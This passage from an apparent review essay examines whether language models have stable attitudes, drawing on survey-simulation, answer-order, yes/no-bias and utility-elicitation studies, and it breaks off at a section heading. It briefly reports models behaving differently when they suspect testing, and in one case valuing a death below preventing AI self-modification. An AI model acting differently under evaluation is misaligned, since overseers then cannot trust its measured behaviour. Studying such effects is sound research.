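Suppose the log-odds that a model calls politicians honest are −1 when it is asked nothing else. A researcher then tries many different first questions, each time removing the trace of the model's first answer. If the log-odds always return to −1, the model's disposition was intact and the earlier answer had only interfered with its expression. If they are −1 after a question about competence but +2 after one about pay, the earlier question is still affecting the answer, and the model is constructing its evaluation from the conversation. The researcher should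 use models whose answers to single questions don't change under the removal, so that the test is fair to the first explanation.

A return to −1 would still not rule out that the model constructs the same attitude each time it is asked. To find a stored attitude in the stronger sense, researchers would have to identify an evaluation of politicians in the network's activity before any question about them, change it, and measure the effect on several answers. A more favourable evaluation should make the model more likely to call politicians honest and competent, and less likely to call them overpaid. If all three answers move towards yes, the researchers have probably changed only the model's tendency to say yes.

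## What simulated surveys show about wording, format and spread

When a question opens a fresh conversation, no earlier answer can affect the response, but the question's wording and the layout of its options still can. Much of the evidence on this comes from attempts to use models in place of survey respondents.

Argyle and colleagues began this work in 2023 and called it silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, invented life stories based on the demographic details of real participants in a long-running American election survey, and its answers reproduced the survey's distributions of opinion. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) notes that Argyle and colleagues compared groups and did not check whether the model matched individuals. Also in 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found that the probabilities models assigned to answer labels differed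 substantially from the opinions of the American public, even when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group.

According to a summary of this research in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), later studies have often found that simulated samples match human averages but vary too little. Other researchers have asked whether the answers depend on the content of the questions at all.

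### What remains after shuffling the options

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and varied which option came first and carried the label A. An unbiased model would pick A as often as any other letter, or half the time when there are two options. Every model deviated substantially from this, the smallest most of all.

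Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders, which cancels any preference for a letter or position. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to an even split, whatever the question. Most Americans answer no when asked if they have given birth in the past year, but the base models' adjusted answers were about as balanced on that question as on whether the person is male or female. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but were still closer to an even split than to the answers of the US population or of any state. GPT-4 matched people most closely, yet only 6 of its 25 answers were nearer to the census than to an even split.

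This could explain some earlier findings about whose opinions models share. A model that splits 50–50 on every yes/no question will look closer to a group that splits 55–45 than to one that splits 85–15, regardless of what either group believes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found that base models were closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the nearest to an even split in the same polls.

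A census questionnaire is an odd test of attitudes, because a model has no sex or health insurance and could reasonably split its answers evenly. But models also appeared to agree most with evenly divided groups on about 1,500 American opinion questions and 2,300 international ones.

Averaging over answer orders can also hide a real leaning. Suppose the content of a question adds 1 to the log-odds of one of two options, and the letter A adds 3 to whichever option it labels. The model chooses the option favoured by content with probability 0.98 when it is A (log-odds of 4) and 0.12 when it is B (log-odds of −2). The average is 0.55, but it would be 0.73 without the letter's effect. On the measure of evenness that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, where 1 is a perfectly even split, 0.55 scores 0.99. A nearly even average therefore shows that format has a strong effect, but content may have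 one too.

Newer models depend much less on the order of the options. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, listing an option first gave it an average advantage of only 2.1 percentage points, but the effect varied by model and format. In follow-up questions, GPT-5-mini accounted for most of the remaining order effects, which favoured the first option by about 16 points in one format and the last by about 23 points in another.

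### Familiar biases and unfamiliar ones

People tend to favour early options in written surveys and late ones when an interviewer reads the options aloud. If models had learned to answer as people do, they might show the same biases. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, Tjuatja and colleagues tested this and found that models did not show human-like biases, including the tendency to agree with a statement, and that their answers changed after wording changes that don't affect people.

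Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended the test to 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They altered each question in ten ways, for instance by reversing the options, removing "Don't know", adding typing errors or paraphrasing. Nine models answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Every model chose the option listed first in the original question more often when it came last, with increases ranging from 5% to about 2,000%.

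Larger models were generally steadier. After the reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions, Llama-3.3-70B on 50%, and Llama-3.2-1B on none. Paraphrasing affected all the models.

Other experiments have found a preference for the first option. Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia asked ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 which of two sets of items was more like a third, according to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025). Across 64,800 trials, the models chose the first option about 64% of the time, and telling ChatGPT that the order didn't matter made no significant difference. When Brucks and Toubia averaged over prompts with different orders, labels and framings, the figure fell to 50%. But this average can't show whether the models were judging similarity at all, because a model that always chose the first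 option would also average 50% if each option came first half the time.

Paraphrase tests suggest more stable attitudes when researchers measure how far answers move. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight different prompts led to inconsistent answers on 56.3% of 249 questions from the World Values Survey. An answer can be inconsistent without changing sides, as when a model moves from "rather important" to "very important". On 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it.

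*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) found that many models were especially inconsistent when an antonym reversed the meaning of a yes/no question. Many also answered yes more often when the wording invited agreement. Some of these tendencies were present before the models' further training.

### Formats that change a model's apparent culture

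Sensitivity to format matters most when it is larger than the difference a researcher wants to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this for cultural values with 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. In five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

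They also tested preferences indirectly by having GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asking the models to rate which version they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preference on three of six cultural dimensions. Preferences on the hierarchy dimension hardly changed in any such test, except slightly when the number of points on the scale varied.

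In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale offered it. Khan and colleagues conclude that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

The survey experiments show that one format is a poor basis for a claim about a model's culture, but they don't show how much of a stance would remain without the effects of format. GPT-4o's answer clearly depends on whether it may decline to choose, but it declined every time it could, which is itself a consistent disposition. The survey experiments also ran at temperature 0, where a drop in an option's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can reverse the answer.

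### Telling a stance from its wording

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied one feature of the question at a time. The study tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. Its main analysis uses 18 moral dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule.

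A model first answers "Do you APPROVE" of breaking the rule, and in a separate conversation "Do you OPPOSE" it. Only that word differs. Suppose it says yes to the first question 30% of the time and to the second 20% of the time. It therefore says no to the second 80% of the time, which also counts as support for breaking the rule. The two rates of support are 0.30 and 0.80, and Huang combines them in two ways:

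stance = 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10

pull towards "yes" = 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50

Both run from −1 to 1. This model slightly favours breaking the rule, but it strongly tends to say no. An auditor who asked only the first question would conclude that the model disapproves of breaking the rule, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it approves.

The instruction also has to print "yes" or "no" first, so some of the pull could be towards a position on the page. Suppose the −0.50 came from prompts that printed "yes" first, and the pull is −0.30 when "no" comes first. A preference for the first position favours "yes" in one case and "no" in the other, so half the sum of the two pulls gives the effect of the word and half the difference gives the effect of position:

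word = (−0.50 − 0.30) / 2 = −0.40

position = (−0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = −0.10

The negative position effect means that this model leans towards whichever word comes last.

Letters can then replace the words, with A meaning yes in some prompts and no in others. Huang varies the question, the meaning of the letters and the printed order independently. If a model still prefers the affirmative answer after all of these have balanced out, Huang calls the preference verdict attachment. Here are the results for three models without extended reasoning:

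| Model | Pull towards "yes" when printed first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

To score −0.91, Sonnet 4.5 must have answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. More than three-quarters of this bias came from the word "no" and the rest from its position, neither of which has anything to do with the dilemma.

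GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased when it answers "yes" or "no", but strongly prefers the affirmative answer when it answers with letters instead. This preference may be specific to the verbs used. When Huang reversed the question's meaning by rewriting all of it, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

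Huang also measured stance without yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was, in 24 versions that differed in features such as wording and scale. The typical variation between versions was about 0.14 for the median configuration, on the same range from −1 to 1. In another test, the models gave open-ended replies about what they would do. They chose a course in 97.5% of replies, and these choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

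The format therefore caused most of the apparent inconsistency in the worst yes/no results, and the underlying ordering of the dilemmas was fairly stable. That is good evidence of a disposition in the weights, but not evidence that the models store a verdict on each dilemma. The dilemmas are also well known and may have appeared in the training data.

More reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's pull moved 0.70 closer to zero, and every measured bias was small in Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting. But a small average bias can also come from saturation. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and in Huang's fitted model, its small average bias results from two large opposing biases. GPT-5.4-mini's answers hardly moved without reasoning, although it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and its answers could easily have shifted.

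The same problem appears outside moral dilemmas. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether it would be wise to act, and then whether it would be unwise, a mistake or something to avoid. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" to both kinds of question, so the first wording alone would have made them look cautious.

### When the label and the written answer differ

Averaging over formats doesn't help if the researcher reads the answer from the first token but the model gives it later in the reply. Suppose a chatbot's reply begins with "A" with probability 0.02, with "B" with probability 0.01, and otherwise with "I", as in "I would choose". Rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.67. But 97% of replies begin with "I", and most of those could end by choosing B. Earlier work that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite found such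 mismatches between first-token probabilities and written answers in instruction-tuned models.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods of getting survey answers from language models, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models. The methods differed significantly in how closely their answers matched people's, and those that restrict the model to valid options did best overall. Restricted methods are therefore useful for predicting survey answers, but it is less clear that they suit auditing a chatbot, because the chatbot may rarely give the restricted answer in conversation.

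In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický found that a model's measured similarity to people's values also depends on whether it reasons before answering and whether its answers are sampled or always built from the most likely token. Depending on the setup, the usual method can overstate or understate how similar a model is to people.

### Right averages from the wrong respondents

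A simulated population can have roughly the right average but too little disagreement within groups. Suppose 80% of city residents and 40% of rural residents support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. Overall support is 60%. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each description will report 50%, which is fairly close, but it will show no disagreement within either group. If rural support were 60% instead, the model would report that everyone supports the policy.

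In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate each of the 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey 30 times, on questions about immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied too little. Answers to different questions were also correlated differently than among real Singaporeans, which can't be detected by checking one question at a time.

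Researchers usually ask simulated respondents each question in a separate conversation, partly to avoid order effects. Lam and colleagues also tried asking for all of a respondent's answers in one prompt, and the results were at least as faithful. Separate conversations may therefore add little realism, since people also answer a questionnaire in one sitting.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared simulated samples with a crude alternative that draws each answer independently from the population's answers to that question, so that a respondent's opinions are unrelated to each other. Under the main settings, this alternative matched the range of real respondents better than any of the language models did. Correcting the models' overall answer rates alone reversed this result, which suggests that the models had captured some real connections between opinions.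 The models still did worse than a simple statistical model that includes those connections, at every temperature and amount of reasoning tested.

Checking only averages can mislead. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate instant noodle purchases from an unpublished Korean experiment, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Models that matched people's average behaviour well could still get the distribution badly wrong, and prompting for more explicit reasoning made the match worse.

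It would be unfair to expect a simulation to match a person's answers perfectly, because those answers contain measurement error. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a project that built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans and scored each one relative to how consistently the real person answered the same questions twice.

Too little spread in the answers is a serious fault in a simulated population, but it isn't evidence against the model having an attitude, because the model is only one respondent.

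### Whose attitude a persona expresses

Giving a model a persona makes it harder to tell whose attitude the answer expresses. If the prompt describes a devout 70-year-old farmer, the model can predict the farmer's view of divorce without having one itself.

The more a persona includes, the more of the model's answer it supplies. Most personas list traits such as age and education. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue that these are only proxies for the values that shape people's answers, and they build personas from survey responses about those values instead. This is a sensible way to simulate a population, but when a persona describes someone as valuing tradition highly, an answer in favour of traditional families is mainly an inference from the prompt.

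Even when a prompt describes the respondent, the answer still depends on how the model uses that description. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* gave models a traveller's age, education and departure airport, and asked for the probability of each of 300 destinations. The top destinations from the main model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed little after a few repetitions. Llama models of different sizes disagreed with one another more than any one of them changed when the prompt did. Training has therefore fixed something in each model, but it may be a belief about travellers rather than the model's own preference for certain destinations.

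Tendencies that persist when a model is given a persona may be better evidence of its own disposition. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested 10 models in 11 languages and found that asking for a country's perspective moved answers only part of the way towards that country's values, leaving a systematic bias. Similarly, in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale.

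If a model's answers lean the same way when it is given personas from different countries, the lean could be an attitude that the prompt can't override. It could also come from ignorance of those countries, or from a trained reluctance to stereotype their people. Answers near the middle of the scale fit the last two explanations particularly well. A researcher could distinguish between those two by asking the model what percentage of people in each country hold a view. If its estimates are accurate but the persona answers don't reflect them, ignorance isn't the cause.

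### What averaging can and can't remove

Repeating one prompt removes only the random variation between answers, and recent models often show little of it. In Huang's rating task, 40% of the repeated prompts got the same answer every time, even at temperature 1. For the median configuration, about 10% of the variation between versions of a question came from chance differences between repetitions, and the other 90% came from the versions themselves.

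Suppose a single rating has a variance of 1 around the model's average, with 0.9 from the version of the question and 0.1 from chance. Asking one version 100 times reduces the variance of the result to

0.9 + 0.1 / 100 = 0.901

Asking ten different versions once each reduces it to

0.9 / 10 + 0.1 / 10 = 0.10

The second design uses a tenth of the questions and leaves about a ninth of the variance, assuming the effects of the ten versions are unrelated. If all ten share a bias, such as a tendency to answer "no", averaging won't remove it.

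Researchers can cancel a shared bias by balancing the design if they know how to reverse the bias's direction. This is why Huang asks about both approving and opposing. Balancing can't cancel a bias that nobody has thought to reverse, or correct what a model gets wrong about the world. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) used models to simulate human experts' answers to security surveys. The models' answers varied too little between runs for chance to explain how far they were from the experts' answers, so more runs would only have measured that gap more precisely.

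In other cases an average can be calculated but doesn't describe any attitude. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose, but declined to rank them when that was an option. Averaging the two results gives a weak ranking, which GPT-4o didn't express in either format.

The language of a question can create the same difficulty. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) asked models value-laden multiple-choice questions in several languages. On some questions, every model answered consistently and agreed with the others, while on other questions the answers varied. All of the consistent instruction-tuned models also seemed to answer certain questions differently in particular languages. If a model reliably answers yes in one language and no in another, averaging the two gives 50%, which makes the model look undecided even though its answer in each language is predictable.

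## Whether many choices reveal one stable set of preferences

The wording or layout of a question can easily explain one answer. It is much harder to explain thousands of choices that way if they all fit a single ranking, and this is the best argument that language models have stable preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the argument in *Utility Engineering*, using 23 models and 500 outcomes. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select pairs that seemed close in value and that involved rarely compared outcomes.

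### A utility for every outcome

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a fixed mean μ, following a bell curve with variance σ². The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

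P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the mean utilities are 2 for a fall in global poverty, 1 for a kayak and 0 for a US government shutdown, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1 for every pair, and the probabilities are:

- poverty falls, over the kayak: Φ(1) = 0.84
- the kayak, over the shutdown: Φ(1) = 0.84
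- poverty falls, over the shutdown: Φ(2) = 0.98

Researchers infer the utilities from the choices, and the third pair tests whether one set of utilities can explain all the choices. Under the Thurstonian model, the first two results imply that the language model will choose the fall in poverty over the shutdown at least 84% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, no means and variances could fit all three results.

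Larger models did better on this kind of test. Their utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fit. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. A model that chose at random in all three comparisons would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

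Mazeika and colleagues read this trend as evidence that values emerge as models grow. If models only picked up scattered biases from their training text, there would be little reason for their choices to become more orderly with scale. The researchers also found that the utility that the largest models assigned to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

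A simpler explanation for much of the consistency in these choices is that larger models encode more knowledge of what people consider good and bad. Ranking an asteroid strike below a kayak, for example, only requires knowing what an asteroid strike would do. The utilities of different models also became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. But if this knowledge reliably guides choices, it would still be a disposition in the weights.

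The most direct evidence for stored evaluations comes from the models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the outcome's utility from that activity. In larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted to the choices. The activity therefore contained information about how the model would rank an outcome before the model had seen an alternative. But the probes may have relied on information about how most people would judge the outcome, and the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether the choices changed.

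### What the fit survived

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages and with different wordings, option labels, punctuation and spelling errors. They also placed the questions after long records of software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

These checks make it unlikely that the overall ranking is an artefact of one prompt. They are weaker evidence about the order of outcomes with similar value, because a correlation across outcomes as different as asteroid strikes and kayaks will stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes swap ranks.

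Some of the results depend on fine differences. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* differs by 2.3, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10. GPT-4o's choices implied roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the rate grows exponentially with the gap, an error of only 0.7 in the gap would double or halve it. GPT-4o also declined to rank countries in this way when Khan and colleagues gave it a neutral option.

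Forced choices create a similar problem when a model picks whichever option is labeled A, even after the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference and average the results from the two orders into an even split. In support, they report that averaging made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. But averaging can hide a real leaning, as it can in simulated surveys.

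### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choosing the kayak had no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing crossword clues, even when both kinds of work required equally long answers. The difference grew with the models' general capability.

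In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Nearly all of them liked best the questions that researchers had generated to prompt writing similar to what models produced when allowed to write freely. The models also preferred well-written questions, which may have given the generated questions an advantage over real ones from Quora. Rankings of the question types were similar across models, with a median correlation of 0.79.

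These choices are better evidence of dispositions than answers about imaginary outcomes, because the model had to act on what it chose. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the dispositions have no obvious source in training. Companies want chatbots that will do tedious work, so they have little reason to train an aversion to it. But the experiment included no base models, so it can't show where the aversion came from.

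More capable models again made fewer cyclic choices, with a correlation of −0.67 for the Quora questions, or −0.60 without the six models that most favoured one position. In a third experiment, on tasks from different occupations, the correlation was only −0.25 among the 13 models without a strong position bias, too weak to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because they consider a model whose choices form cycles incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues would count some of the same behaviour as indifference, so the size of the trend depends partly on how researchers treat a model that keeps choosing option A.

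Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which may change their answers. Wang and colleagues think this matters less when a model has to do the task it chooses and neither choice is obviously right.

### One ranking or several

The Thurstonian model treats departures from the ranking as noise. Cycles could also come from several rankings, each perfectly consistent. Suppose a model ranks three jokes in one of these ways, each a third of the time:

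- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

If a model ranks three options A-B-C in a third of conversations, B-C-A in another third, and C-A-B in the rest, it will choose A over B in two-thirds of conversations, B over C in two-thirds, and C over A in two-thirds. The combined choices form a cycle even though each choice followed a consistent ranking. Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

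*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. They judged every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

The first test used a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens more often. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item could explain. They still did so when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive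 rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

That doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives every outcome its own variance. Suppose A ranks just above B and B just above C, but only C's utility varies much. A could then beat B 99.9% of the time and C only 65% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. But unequal variances can't explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

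Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own weight and amount of noise. To count the rankings in use, they took the exponential of the entropy of the weights. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Parentheses mark fits that the researchers flagged as unreliable:

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations |
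|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | (1.64) | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | (3.49) | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | (2.81) | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The mixtures usually predicted new pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and they helped most on half-lives and the car dilemmas. But in simulated data, the method was less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer, so the highest counts of rankings are uncertain.

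The column on cities shows that a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order, but Denver was 41st of the 50 cities in DeepSeek-R1's main ranking and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They think the moral rankings reflect a plurality of values, but a model that is confused about particular people in the dilemmas could produce the same statistics as one with two moral outlooks.

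The mixture also doesn't show that a model adopts one ranking and keeps it for a while. The fit treats each comparison as a separate draw, so the mixture is one way of describing a table of probabilities. A better test would check whether several choices in the same conversation follow the same ranking, without letting earlier answers influence later ones.

Gemma 4 31B also violated strong stochastic transitivity in the car dilemmas, but for this model, at least, a single noisy ranking still described the choices well and fit them best. That ranking mostly favored sparing children and pregnant women, and it resembled the main ranking in a large collection of human answers.

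### Changing the task around the choice

Mazeika and colleagues' prompts all asked only for a choice, even the ones that followed software engineering records. Most people use a chatbot to get something done, so *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the deployment context, meaning the task a model is doing when it makes a value-laden choice. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or it had no task beyond the question. It could reason within that task before choosing A or B. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

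In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), when about 15 would be expected by chance. For Llama-3.3-70B alone, changing the context also produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%.

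Compared with its own average, every model favoured richer countries more when it had no task and poorer countries more when it was writing a video blog. Having no task is therefore another context, and an audit that only asks questions without a task will give a biased picture of a model's preferences in other contexts.

The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI. The overall order hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

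The exchange rates were much less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose that when the model is writing a news article, preventing a death has a utility of 3.0 and a million dollars has a utility of 1.5. In a Reddit post, the utilities are 3.2 and 0.8. The model ranks preventing the death first, the money second and no change last in both contexts, but the exchange rate rises from 2 to 4.

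For each pair of outcomes, they compared the largest ratio across the five contexts with the smallest. The median factor was 2.47, averaged over the models:

| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Outcomes that changed rank | Median factor for exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33 |
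| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68 |

Comparing the largest of five ratios with the smallest exaggerates the typical change, since sampling error alone would make them differ. The average change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, which is still a large error in an estimate of how much a model values a life. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but for none of them when the task was a news article.

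Someone who thinks models have stable preferences can reply that a different task may call for a different answer. A video blogger and a news reporter should write different things about the country with the best vibes, and a good assistant will choose what suits the piece. The model's own preference could stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't separate a change in the model's preference from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Adapting to those expectations might explain why the most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to context.

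This reply works well for choices about tone but badly for choices about lives, because whether a death in one region matters more than a death in another doesn't depend on who will read the essay. If the model was only guessing at its readers' opinions, an auditor should still want to know about those guesses, because they can determine what it does in deployment.

Those who think models construct their preferences during questioning can also reply to Mazeika and colleagues that coherence within one format may come from the format. If every prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer, the model may weigh outcomes the same way each time, but weigh them differently in another task. People's valuations can likewise be consistent with one another even when they start from an arbitrary number. A ranking that predicts choices across contexts is therefore much stronger evidence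 of stable preferences than one that closely fits a single context. By that standard, the models' broad priorities are stable, but the rates at which they trade one outcome for another change with the context.

### What models say and what they choose

Models' statements about their principles may not match their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions and then put them in specific situations. GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a scenario where it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve if that would hit one person, but not if it would hit two.

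Gu and colleagues measured the gap as the change in the probability of following a principle between general and specific questions. If a model endorses the principle in 90% of general questions and follows it in 50% of specific ones, the gap is 0.40. Across 23 sets of questions, the average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, though it made choices in specific situations.

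Several of these gaps are not real contradictions. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model played the role of Peter or Kate and was asked whom it liked. An opinion about what people do isn't a preference, and Peter and Kate may have different tastes. Wang and colleagues also object that the specific situations were hypothetical, so choices in them didn't reveal preferences in the usual sense. Gu and colleagues themselves don't think sensitivity to context is necessarily bad.

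*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using invented pairs of drugs, policies and software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all of them. The language model chose one and named the attribute that mattered most. From 400 problems per theme, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each attribute had in the model's choices.

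Suppose the weights for drugs are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.4 for adherence and 1.0 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on adherence, and drug B is one level better on safety. The log-odds of choosing A are

1.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 − 1.0 × 1 = 1.3

which is a probability of 0.79. Efficacy contributes the most towards A, so a model that names adherence has given the wrong reason by this measure.

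The weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the one with the largest contribution only 61% of the time. If the levels are random, a model that named any attribute on which its chosen option was better would match about half the time, so 61% is not impressive. Some of the mismatches occurred when the largest contributions were close in size. When the largest contribution was much larger than the next, the named attribute was wrong in only 11% of cases.

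Freedman and Toni also removed attributes from the descriptions in 314 cases where the attribute the model named wasn't the one with the largest contribution. Removing the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named attribute. The model's choices therefore predict what it will do next better than its explanation does.

As with Jenke and King's invented candidates, the weights describe a fairly stable way of constructing an evaluation, not a stored one.

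In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) asked whether such weights carry over from tests to strategic situations. They gave three open-weight models 15 short tests, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else, and had them play three games about shared resources. From the tests and the games separately, they estimated the weight each model gave to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and the environment. They allowed for habits that could distort the estimates, such as repeating the previous move or looking only one round ahead.

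Estimates from the tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, but estimates from one game did help predict play in the others. Most of the models' instructions described what to value, so some of the consistency between games may have come from the prompt. The same instructions accompanied the tests, so they can't explain why the tests predicted play so poorly. An auditor who wants to know how a model will negotiate should probably observe it in actual negotiations.

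### How training affects what can change a preference

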